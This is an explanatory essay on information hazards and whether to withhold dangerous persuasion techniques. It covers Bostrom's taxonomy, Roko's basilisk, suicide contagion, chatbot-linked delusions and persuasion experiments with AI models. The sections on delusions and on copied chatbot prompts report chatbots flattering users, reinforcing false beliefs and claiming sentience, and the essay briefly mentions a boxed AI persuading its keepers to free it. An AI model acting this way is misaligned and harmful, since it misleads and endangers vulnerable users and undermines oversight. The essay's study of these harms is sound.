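# Information hazards and the case for withholding dangerous persuasion techniques from publication

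## Information hazards, memetic hazards and persuasion techniques

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. The standard examples are technical, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a bomb, but some writers also apply the idea to persuasion. Suppose a psychologist finds a way of steering a conversation that gets a large share of strangers to hand over money they had meant to keep. If she publishes it, other psychologists can check the finding and readers may recognise the method when someone tries it on them, but people who want to use the method can also learn it.

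A philosopher whose reasoning might leave readers in despair faces a similar decision, as does a writer on artificial intelligence who believes he knows what a very capable machine would say to persuade its keepers to release it. Some people in that position think the responsible choice is to stay silent, and they describe what they are withholding in terms that suit viruses and bombs better than arguments.

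### Bostrom's definition and his catalogue

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False information can also hurt people, as when a patient takes a carcinogenic drug because someone told him it was safe, but Bostrom leaves it out because he thinks many such cases are obvious.

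Because the definition refers to "risk", a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology counts as an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis pointed out in a summary of the concept. The group suggested a weaker label, "potential information hazard", for cases in which nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. Without such a limit, the term would apply to all biological research. Information is also always hazardous to somebody in particular. Information that helps the police arrest a criminal is a hazard to the criminal, and Bostrom accepts that consequence. Calling information a hazard is therefore not enough to show that anyone should withhold it.

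Bostrom classifies information hazards by how the information is conveyed and by the kind of harm it does, so one text can fall under several headings. The first classification includes data hazards, which come from specific data such as a virus's genetic sequence, and idea hazards, where a general idea creates the risk without any detailed specification. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility, even one already in the open literature. Public debate about defence against viral weapons, for example, narrows an attacker's search through the countless ways of doing harm. An evocation hazard comes from how something is presented, since a vivid description of an event can trigger mental processes that a dry account would not.

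Bostrom classifies some information hazards by the kind of harm they cause. An enemy hazard is the threat that grows when an adversary learns something useful, such as the plans for a new weapon obtained by spies. An ideological hazard arises when an idea combines with other ideas, some of them false, and leads a person in a bad direction although nobody intended it. In Bostrom's example, Bob has resolved to do whatever a certain scripture commands but doesn't know that it commands him to drink sea water, so telling him what it contains could injure him. A neuropsychological hazard comes from how human brains work. In 1997 an episode of a Japanese cartoon showed an explosion with a strobe effect, and ambulances took 685 children to hospital, because flickering light can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

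The psychologist's method would fall under several of these headings. Merely revealing that someone can talk strangers out of their savings within an hour is an idea hazard, because it shows other people that a search for such a method would succeed. A full script is closer to a data hazard. Announcing which of fifty well-known sales tricks works best would create an attention hazard, even though all fifty are in the textbooks.

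Bostrom says little about persuasion. He remarks that gullible people often have reason to avoid highly persuasive people. He also warns that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task, might use a text channel to persuade someone to release it from confinement. In the AI-box experiment, two people act out this scenario, one playing the AI and the other its gatekeeper.

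He catalogues harms without saying what anyone should do about them, and he does not estimate how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. In many cases, he thinks, the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. Where the danger lies in partial information, as with some ideological hazards, the remedy may be to tell people more. He ends with two possible attitudes, choosing which areas of knowledge to promote or staying loyal to free inquiry, and does not pick between them. But he observes that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising loyalty to free inquiry is itself an information hazard, because norms of truthful reporting are fragile and convenient exceptions could wear them away.

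### Harm to the knower and harm to others

Bostrom's definition covers both knowledge that harms the person who has it and knowledge that enables that person to harm others. In everyday usage, many people use "infohazard" only for the unusual case of knowledge that harms the person who has it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, would restrict "infohazard" to information that harms the person who learns it. His example in *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* is a spoiler, since someone halfway through a novel might pay a penny not to hear the ending. Seeing the DNA sequence of smallpox would not affect his own thinking, but he would prefer that nobody had it, and he settled on "exfohazard" for information of that sort. He worries that "infohazard" has picked up mystical overtones from cases where information harms the knower, and that speakers carry these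 over to ordinary secrets.

Ray (2020), in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, had proposed the opposite solution, keeping "infohazard" for Bostrom's broad sense and calling information that harms the knower a "cognitohazard". Replying later to Yudkowsky's post, Ray conceded that "cognitohazard" had not caught on, and added that people in biodefence still sometimes use "infohazard" as Bostrom did.

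In a 2020 lecture, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute divided harmful knowledge into finer categories, which Liu and Writer explain in plain words in *Can knowledge hurt you*. Some knowledge harms the knower by its nature. Some harms the knower only by destroying a valuable state of mind, such as suspense, or the confidence of a team that will play badly if it expects to lose. Some lets a person harm others, through malice or incompetence.

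"Memetic hazard" is a common name for an idea or text that harms the person who takes it in. Some writers instead use it for any harmful idea that spreads easily, whoever it harms. The term suits the study of persuasion better than Bostrom's "information hazard" because it does not require the idea to be true.

The disagreement over terms matters because the remedies differ. Liu and Writer mention content warnings and spoiler-free zones, which work because readers who do not want the information can avoid it. A warning at the start of a fraudster's manual would not protect potential victims, because the people who would misuse the manual would keep reading.

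### Arguments, techniques and manipulation

An argument offers reasons for a conclusion, and it is good if those reasons are true and support the conclusion. A persuasion technique is a repeatable way of changing what people believe or do, which one person can describe and another can learn. It is judged by whether it works. A mathematics teacher who begins with the easiest step of a proof is using a technique, but she is still giving her pupils only reasons. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of offering reasons. It does not require a technique that someone could write down, since children manipulate people without being taught.

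That account of manipulation is a working definition, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three rough groups. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this leaves out nagging and guilt trips, because the target notices them. If it means any influence that is not rational, it also covers dressing smartly for an interview. The second group treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to plant a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason, but peer pressure need not trick anyone. The third describes it as pressure that falls short of coercion, though most theorists in this group claim only that some manipulation is like this.

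Claudia Mills, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, gives a trickery theory of manipulation. She holds that a manipulator presents bad reasons as good ones while knowing they are bad. On her view, the same fallacious paragraph can be manipulation or an honest mistake, depending on whether the person presenting it believes the reasoning. Neither a reader nor an editor deciding whether to print it can tell which it is from the text alone.

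AI researchers have run into the same difficulty. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of persuasion, but acknowledge that they are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. They also distinguish between harm in the process of persuasion and harm in its outcome. Manipulation always involves some harm in the process because it fails to respect the target's autonomy, whatever the outcome. Rational persuasion can still lead to a harmful outcome. For example, someone may persuade you with good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal when neither of you knows that the child is allergic to it.

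El-Sayed and colleagues also exclude from their study general information about which persuasive strategies exist or how to manipulate people, though they include a campaign message that an AI system writes and a person can send word for word. When an author is deciding whether to publish a technique, most of the material is of the excluded kind. Unlike a published argument, which affects its readers, a published technique mostly affects the people its readers use it on, who may never see the publication.

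### The false argument that persuades

Suppose an entirely fallacious argument convinces one listener in five to sign over a house. Because its conclusion is false, the argument seems to fall outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. Yet it also seems like something a cautious author would withhold.

The example of Bob and the sea water suggests how to resolve this problem. The command to drink sea water is presumably a false moral claim, but Bob is harmed by the true report that his scripture contains it. Similarly, "you should sign over your house" is false, but "this argument gets one listener in five to sign over a house" is true. A swindler who reads the second sentence, with the argument attached, has learned a fact they can use.

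This solution cannot extend to every falsehood, because any lie becomes true information if one puts "somebody says that" in front of it, and the restriction to truth would then exclude nothing. Recasting a false argument as true information is fair when the harm depends on someone knowing that the argument works. It is strained when the only harm is that the reader believes the false conclusion, since Bostrom set aside the ordinary harm that falsehoods do. The same page can therefore be a memetic hazard for the reader who signs over his own house and give a swindler an information hazard in Bostrom's strict sense.

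*Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* describes a related confusion about ideas that are either false or dangerous, when nobody yet knows which. Examples include unproven insights into dangerous technologies and, as one reader suggested, Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew of it and did not help. Both possibilities are reasons not to pass the idea on, since there is little to gain from spreading nonsense. Onlookers wrongly infer from the silence that the idea must be true, or that the silent person is a fool for believing it. The post recommends calling such ideas "infohazardous if true".

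This works well for claims about a technique, because either the psychologist's method does what she thinks and is dangerous, or it does not and there is little to publish. It works less well for arguments, because an argument can persuade whether or not its conclusion is true. Another reader of the post gave the example of the Northwest Passage, which many European explorers searched for even though it did not exist in the form they hoped for.

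### Five cases

The table sorts five things an author might consider withholding. Its "psychological reaction hazard" is Bostrom's term for information that saddens or disappoints the person who receives it, such as news of a son's death that reaches his dying mother.

| What the author would publish | Who suffers | How the harm comes about | Bostrom's nearest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for a weapon | The weapon's victims | A reader gains the means of attack | Data, enemy |
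| A distressing thought | The reader | Understanding it, or dwelling on it, is enough | Psychological reaction, evocation |
| An extremist recruiter's script | Recruits, then the people their group attacks | Other recruiters copy it; an unwary reader may also join | Data, ideological |
| A sound argument for an unwelcome conclusion | Perhaps the reader, perhaps third parties, perhaps nobody | Readers see a reason and respond to it | Psychological reaction, ideological |
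| A fraudster's method | The people whom new fraudsters cheat | A reader gains know-how | Data, attention |

The recipe and the distressing thought are the clear cases, and they have almost nothing in common. The recipe can be dangerous without changing anyone's mind, while the thought gives nobody new power over others. Advice that suits one will usually be wrong for the other, so an author who cites the dangers of weapons research to justify withholding a gloomy essay needs to explain why the comparison holds.

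The recruiter's script fits both categories, because it teaches readers how to recruit and may also convert them. An author can do a good deal to reduce the risk of conversion by changing how the script is presented. A paraphrase with comments would still inform a rival recruiter but would be less likely to win over a lonely nineteen-year-old. Bostrom calls a risk that depends on presentation an evocation hazard.

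A sound argument for an unwelcome conclusion is a doubtful example of an information hazard, since people are often better off for learning a disagreeable truth. When such an argument does lead to harm, the cause tends to be something else that the reader wrongly believed or did not know, rather than the reasoning itself. The argument also gives readers reasons to act, whereas instructions give them only the means, a distinction that T. M. Scanlon made important in the theory of free expression.

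Publishing a fraudster's method does obvious harm, but any potential victim could also read it and use it to protect themselves. Publishing the recipe for a weapon does much less to protect the people it endangers.

### The case for withholding as four premises

Withholding here means an author's own decision not to publish some or all of what they know, as distinct from censorship by a state or a platform. The case for it usually appears in print only in fragments, so the following is a reconstruction.

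1. The content can do harm, either to people who read it or to people on whom readers use it.
2. Publication makes that harm appreciably likelier, or brings it appreciably sooner, than it would otherwise have been.
3. The harm that publication adds exceeds the benefits of publication.
4. Withholding does not itself cost more than it saves.

If all four premises hold, the author should withhold the technique. Let *H* be the size of the harm, *p* its probability if the author publishes, *q* its probability if she does not, *B* the benefits of publishing, and *C* the drawbacks of secrecy other than the loss of *B*, with *H*, *B* and *C* in the same units. The first premise is then that *H* is greater than zero, the second that *p* − *q* is appreciably greater than zero, the third that (*p* − *q*)*H* exceeds *B*, and the fourth that *C* is no larger than (*p* − *q*)*H* − *B*.

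Invented figures show why the second premise needs separate attention. Suppose fraudsters would cheat 1,000 people with the psychologist's method if it came into wide use. Suppose also that the chance of wide use is 50 per cent if she stays silent, because others are working on the same problem, and 52 per cent if she publishes. The expected number of victims after publication is 520, but publication is responsible for only 20 of them. If her article would also forewarn 30 people whom fraudsters would otherwise have cheated, the third premise fails, and so does the case for withholding.

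In real cases, *q* is seldom known. Liu and Writer recount that in the 1990s someone anonymously posted a simpler way of making fentanyl online, that illegal laboratories adopted it, and that this contributed to the later wave of overdose deaths. This is good evidence for the first premise, but how far it supports the second depends on how soon the laboratories would have found an equally simple method themselves. Authors also cannot assume that repeating a published method is harmless, because an attention hazard can raise *p* without adding any new fact.

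The drawbacks under *C* are easy to overlook because withholding information feels like doing nothing. One drawback is that secrets attract attention. In 1945 the United States published the Smyth report, a general account of how its scientists had built the atomic bomb. A few sentences about fission products that hinder a reactor disappeared between two public editions. Liu and Writer report that Soviet researchers noticed the gap and concluded that the effect must be important. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He also cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that insiders gain status from access to secrets and so have a motive to find secrecy necessary.

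Evidence about *p* and *q* alone would not settle the argument. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry notes that how such information should be treated depends partly on moral views, such as whether new knowledge is good in itself. Someone who thinks it is will assign a larger *B* to every true finding, whatever its uses.

Which premise is in question also depends on the case. Hardly anyone doubts that a recipe for a weapon can do harm, so the dispute there is about whether publication adds much. With a distressing thought, the first premise is itself in question, because an author who finds an idea unbearable has not yet shown that others would.

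## Arguments that harm the person who reads them

The first premise is in doubt for a distressing thought partly because people mean different things when they call a text harmful to read. They may mean that it distresses some readers, that it changes what some vulnerable readers do, or that it would overpower almost anyone who took it in. Texts can clearly distress people, as any letter with bad news shows. A text that could overpower almost anyone would justify extreme secrecy, but an author who claims to have one needs evidence that it has that power, not just that it distresses readers.

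### Roko's basilisk

The argument with the worst reputation for harming its readers appeared in July 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. A user called Roko imagined a future superintelligence that was otherwise benevolent and would therefore want to exist as early as possible. He suggested that it might punish people who had known it could exist but had not done all they could to help build it, because the prospect of punishment would push people to help. It would have no motive to punish people who had never heard of the threat, since the threat could not have influenced them. By this reasoning, reading the post put the reader in danger. Roko offered the argument as a reason not to build such a machine. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

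To explain how a machine that does not exist yet could threaten anyone, Roko drew on decision theories that Yudkowsky and others on the site were developing. In these theories, an agent treats its own choice as linked to the choices of anyone who can predict it. For instance, two copies of the same program will make the same move in a game, so each can cooperate knowing that the other will too. Roko argued that a person who understood the future machine well enough would be linked to it in a similar way, so its policy of punishing would influence her before anyone had built the machine.

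Most people who have examined the argument think it fails. Once the machine exists, punishing people for what they did earlier uses up resources and cannot change the past, so under standard decision theory it has no reason to punish them. Under the theories Roko used, the threat works only if the person knows the machine in enough detail that her choice depends on what it will do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, has that knowledge. Without it, the machine does best if people believe the threat and it never carries it out. Someone who has resolved never to give in to blackmail also removes the reason for threatening her.

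Another objection is that one can imagine any number of future machines with conflicting demands, including one that punishes people who did help, and a reader has no reason to appease any particular one. The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is infinite. These objections fall short of a proof, because nobody has finished a decision theory of the kind Roko used or formally shown that agents who follow one could always resist blackmail, but Roko's argument can frighten people even if it is unsound.

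### The ban and what followed

Yudkowsky answered with an angry comment, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from the site until 2015. He gave two reasons at the time. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute, the AI research group where Yudkowsky worked, had terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky did not want other readers to have them. He also wanted to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out threats against people who thought about them in enough detail, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to think about them in that much detail.

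In 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky explained at greater length on Reddit why he had removed Roko's post. He wrote that he had never thought Roko's version of the argument was right, but that it was close to a large class of similar ideas, and he feared that some unknown variant might work. He believed that none of those ideas could benefit anybody, so he saw no reason to leave the post up. He was also indignant that Roko had put the idea on the public internet while believing it would get readers tortured.

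Some critics suspected that Yudkowsky had taken the danger more seriously than he admitted. They pointed to an exchange in which another user, Mitchell Porter, wrote that Yudkowsky thought such blackmail might be possible, and Yudkowsky replied that this was correct as far as he could tell. The exchange fits the 2014 explanation reasonably well, because anyone who fears an unknown variant must think that some blackmail of this sort might be possible.

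In terms of the four premises, Yudkowsky set *B*, the benefits of publication, at zero. Even a remote risk then outweighs the benefits, and only *C*, the drawbacks of secrecy, can count against withholding. He seems to have set both too low. Roko's post warned about a way of designing AI, and the warning would have had some value if the danger had been real. The ban also covered rebuttals, which had value for anyone the idea had already frightened. One critic asked why Yudkowsky and others shouldn't be allowed to debunk the argument on the site if it was irrational to worry.

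Secrecy had large drawbacks. For several years the main account of the affair was on RationalWiki, a website hostile to pseudoscience. Its editors inferred from the deletion that LessWrong's users accepted the argument, and had trouble seeing that Roko had meant it as a criticism of Yudkowsky's plans for AI. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of a webcomic that had mentioned the basilisk, one commenter granted that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the idea, but thought Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned of it there when he had censored all discussion on his own site. Another user argued that the ban had hurt LessWrong's reputation more than the idea had, because it made a fringe thought experiment look like a secret doctrine.

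As with *Spycatcher*, the ban drew attention, and the basilisk became far better known than most forum posts. *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in 2014. The singer Grimes put a character named after it in a music video, and a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* referred to it.

The evidence that Roko's basilisk hurt readers is thin. Besides the person who had nightmares, there is Roko, who later wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* claims that some people were seriously distressed despite being fairly sure the idea was silly, and that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase evidence of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct them. But Gwern, a long-standing user of the site, wrote that only a few members seemed to take the idea very seriously, and Yudkowsky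 said in 2014 that nobody had "actually been bitten by it".

In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, who was associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. On her blog she described coming to believe that hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. Her account is good evidence that an idea like this can take hold of someone, but she held many other unusual beliefs about AI, so it does not establish how she would have fared without this one.

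The publicity also served as a crude test of how harmful the basilisk is. A very large number of people have now come across the argument, and most seem to have treated it as a curiosity or a joke. One LessWrong commenter compared it to the novels of Iain M. Banks, which people read for pleasure even though they feature civilisations that build virtual hells to torment their dead. He thought fear of the basilisk came from giving one far-fetched possibility more attention than it deserved and then getting caught in a loop of anxiety. On that view, the harm depends mostly on the reader's existing beliefs and how prone she is to anxiety.

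A ban on discussing an idea protects people who have not heard of it. In 2010 that was nearly everyone, so quietly deleting the post might have been reasonable. But the ban made the basilisk famous, and the people most at risk were then anxious readers who already knew about it. A rebuttal would have helped them, but the ban prevented LessWrong from publishing one, even though they might have expected to find it there.

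### Suicide after media coverage

The best-measured harm to readers is the "Werther effect", a rise in suicides after news of a suicide. It is named after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, who kills himself and whom readers were said to have imitated.

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun et al., 2020), a meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, pooled studies that compared suicides before and after media reports of real suicides, over periods of two months or less. After reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13 per cent (rate ratio 1.13, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.18, 14 studies). When reports named the method the celebrity had used, suicides by the same method rose by 30 per cent (rate ratio 1.30, interval 1.18 to 1.44, 11 studies). For reporting on suicide in general, the rate ratio was 1.002 per additional article, and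 the interval of 0.997 to 1.008 is compatible with no effect.

The studies' results varied considerably, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs that journals had been more likely to publish positive findings. Studies of this design also cannot establish that the people who died had seen the coverage. Still, the rise in total deaths suggests that coverage did not merely lead people who would have died anyway to choose a different method, since the total would then have stayed the same.

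An effect of this size can occur even if almost every reader is unharmed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 people in a country would normally die by suicide in a given four weeks, and that 20 million people read about a celebrity's death. A 13 per cent rise means 52 more deaths, or about one for every 385,000 readers. An editor who judged the danger by the effect on herself and her colleagues would notice nothing. So a text can cause many deaths by changing what vulnerable people do, even if it has no effect on the typical reader.

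These news reports rarely contain an argument. They may harm struggling readers by giving them someone to identify with and an example to follow. Bostrom calls the risk that people will copy an example a "template hazard" and illustrates it with a bad role model. The finding therefore only indirectly supports an author's fear that her reasoning will injure readers, but it does show that the way a writer tells a story can matter more than its subject.

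The World Health Organization takes the same approach in the 2023 edition of *Preventing suicide: a resource for media professionals*. It advises journalists to avoid prominent placement and needless repetition, to leave out the method and location, and not to glamorise a death or attribute it to a single cause. It also encourages stories about people who came through a crisis, and asks journalists to tell readers where to find help, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom. The guidance does not tell journalists to avoid the subject. Suicide is a public health issue that people need to be able to discuss, and most of the danger seems to lie in details that a responsible report can leave out.

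### Delusions and chatbots

Since 2025, a newer kind of harm from text has drawn a lot of attention. During long conversations with AI chatbots, some people have developed delusions (fixed beliefs that do not yield to contrary evidence) or had existing ones worsen. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis". Many researchers suspect that one cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them.

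Counts of cases vary by source. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) found 17 possible cases in the media and cautioned that no clinician had validated them. By early 2026 the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), which also cites reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These figures establish that people are suffering, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many users had similar conversations without harm, or how many of those affected would have become ill anyway.

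*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations themselves most closely. The researchers obtained about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and used a language model to label each message for 28 features. On a sample, its labels agreed with the majority judgement of human raters 78 per cent of the time. About 15 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21 per cent of their messages, and more than 70 per cent of their messages were sycophantic. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest.

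These findings show what happens inside such conversations, but not what starts them. Moore and colleagues studied only logs that showed delusions, and they had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well. The link between romance and long conversations could run in either direction, since people absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to declare love. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. However, *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests chatbots on conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, found that current models still behave in the same ways.

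Clinical case reports have the advantage that a doctor examined the patient, but each of the three below leaves room for another cause:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. As the title indicates, drugs had brought on the episode.
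- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested she had supernatural powers. When her parents brought her to hospital she also had a fever and had not been sleeping.
- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, tell of a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had already diagnosed psychosis. Here the conversations may have hindered his recovery, but they cannot have been what first made him ill.

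Reviews of the subject are cautious about causes. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism they call provisional, in which a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with heavy use and a sycophantic chatbot. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) points out that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century, so a delusion about a chatbot was not necessarily caused by one. The literature can also look larger than it is. The table of cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) lists a letter of expert commentary as Case 21 and a review article as Case 22.

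The strongest reason to think that healthy people might be affected is theoretical. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates a user who talks to a chatbot inclined to agree with her and updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She can still become confident of something false. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts makes this rarer but does not prevent it, presumably because the chatbot can still mislead her by choosing which facts to mention. The simulation shows that delusional spirals do not require faulty reasoning, but it does not show how often they happen to real people, who can also ask a friend.

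### Text that spreads from chatbot to chatbot

Some of these conversations also seem to spread from one user to another. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. From about April 2025, many of them began posting mystical manifestos written by the chatbot, along with short prompts that would bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Psychosis was uncommon, but Lopez considered most of the relationships parasitic, mainly because the chatbot reinforced its user's false beliefs.

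The post is careful amateur observation, and readers questioned how much it could show. One called the claim that most cases were parasitic "deeply unsupported". Another wanted to know what the users themselves believed, since someone who thinks she is helping a fellow being may be mistaken without being host to a parasite. Lopez replied that proper research was still needed. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, says the parasite comparison had so far been mostly descriptive and asks what it would predict.

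The copied prompts change how a chatbot behaves, and Lopez found that they worked about half the time. Nothing in the post suggests that reading one makes a person deluded. The people in these accounts changed over weeks or months of conversation with a program that answered whatever they said. One commenter reported setting out to study the phenomenon and then spending from April to late June in a state of grandiose belief, while short of sleep. Another reader replied that this sounded like an ordinary manic episode. A printed argument cannot flatter its reader by name or respond to each of her doubts, so the evidence about chatbots is a poor guide to whether published arguments harm readers.

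### The idea of a text that overpowers anyone

The clearest examples of a text that would overpower almost anyone come from fiction. In David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988), a terrorist stencils a pattern on walls that kills whoever looks at it. He wears goggles that break up the image, but he has glimpsed so many fragments that his mind assembles the whole pattern while he is alone in a police cell, and he dies. The story suggests that the pattern acts like a program that the human brain cannot safely run. Like the flashing Japanese cartoon, the pattern does harm without persuading anyone of anything, and the cartoon harmed only a small fraction of its audience.

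An overpowering argument would have to work through understanding. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky gives a general reason to doubt that one could work on every mind. A mind is a physical system that takes in an argument and responds in some way. For any system that accepts the conclusion, one could in principle build another that takes in the same words and rejects it, so no argument can compel every possible mind. Yudkowsky was writing against the hope that a good enough moral argument would bring any AI to share human values.

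His reasoning leaves open whether some argument could compel nearly every human being. Humans are a tiny fraction of all possible minds and are very similar to one another, and some arguments do convince almost everyone who follows them. One example is the proof that there is no largest whole number, since you can add one to any number you name. But accepting a proof only changes a belief. An overpowering text would also have to make its reader act against her interests or wreck her peace of mind, and people differ far more in what they want and fear than in how they reason about numbers.

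A published text also has to use the same words for every reader. Some will not follow the argument, some will reject one of its premises, and others will get bored and stop reading. Roko's basilisk could frighten only readers who accepted several unusual claims about decisions and AI. No documented argument comes close to harming nearly everyone who reads it, though an author who found one might have told nobody.

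Even Langford later wrote a story in which someone survives his pattern. In "Different Kinds of Darkness" (2000), schoolchildren dare one another to look at a weaker version for a few seconds longer each time. When someone attacks their school with the lethal version, a boy who has practised this way is only knocked unconscious when he looks at it.

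## Techniques that help one person manipulate another

A manipulation technique mostly harms people other than its readers, so the weak evidence that some arguments injure their readers does not settle whether to publish such a technique. There is little reason to withhold one unless it works, works for many of the people who might use it, and can be learned from a description.

A technique can meet one condition without meeting the others. For example, a script may work very well for a charming fraudster but for nobody else. Thousands of surgeons can perform an operation that none of them could have learned from a textbook alone.

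Suppose a psychologist's technique for getting money from strangers works on 30 people in 100, while an ordinary request works on 20. Her technique adds 10 successes per 100 attempts. If only half of the people who try it have the right manner, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain falls to 5. If readers of her article pick up only two-fifths of what she does, and the gain shrinks in proportion, it falls to 2. The harm from publishing depends on this gain of 2, although she sees a gain of 10 in her laboratory.

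### What political campaigns achieve

Political campaigns are a good source of a human baseline because they spend heavily on persuasion and researchers can randomize which voters they contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments from the United States and added nine of their own, run with door-to-door canvassers in 2015 and 2016. Their best estimate is that letters, phone calls and visits have zero effect on which candidate people vote for in a general election. Their guess for television and online advertising is the same, based on less evidence.

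There were two exceptions. Contact many months before an election often changed people's minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect wore off before election day, and the same approach usually did nothing when used closer to the vote. Campaigns also had some success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow a party label. Kalla and Broockman think that by the end of a general election most voters have already heard whatever they care to remember, and their party loyalty outweighs everything else.

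In another exception, the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the election season to find out which voters would respond, and then concentrated on them. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. That is a large gain, but it came from expensive data about one electorate in one year, which a rival would not get by reading about the approach.

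Persuasion is unusually hard in a general election because voters hear from both sides for months, whereas a fraudster's victim often hears only from the fraudster. The average effect of zero in general elections is therefore good evidence that professional persuaders have no general method for persuading people at will, but much weaker evidence about what someone can do to an isolated person in private.

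### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Experiments with AI chatbots can better isolate what makes someone persuasive, because researchers can change one thing about the persuader and keep everything else the same. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

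| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| Extra training to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3, which could be chance |
| A second model that chose the most promising of a dozen or more draft replies | 2.3 for openly available models, 0.6 on average for commercial ones |
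| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

Post-training, the later training that developers give a model, mattered more than the model's size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added no more than one point by any method.

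The instructions are especially relevant to publication because an instruction to a chatbot resembles a written description of a technique. The researchers tested eight, several of which came from research on persuasion, including storytelling, recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a method built on long, sympathetic conversation. The most effective instruction was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. Moral recasting and deep canvassing did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

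The models that persuaded best also made the most checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation among all the conditions the researchers tested. The average correlation across the eight instructions was 0.76, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the exact strength of the link is uncertain. Nobody varied the number of claims on its own, so part of the link may be due to something else that makes a message convincing.

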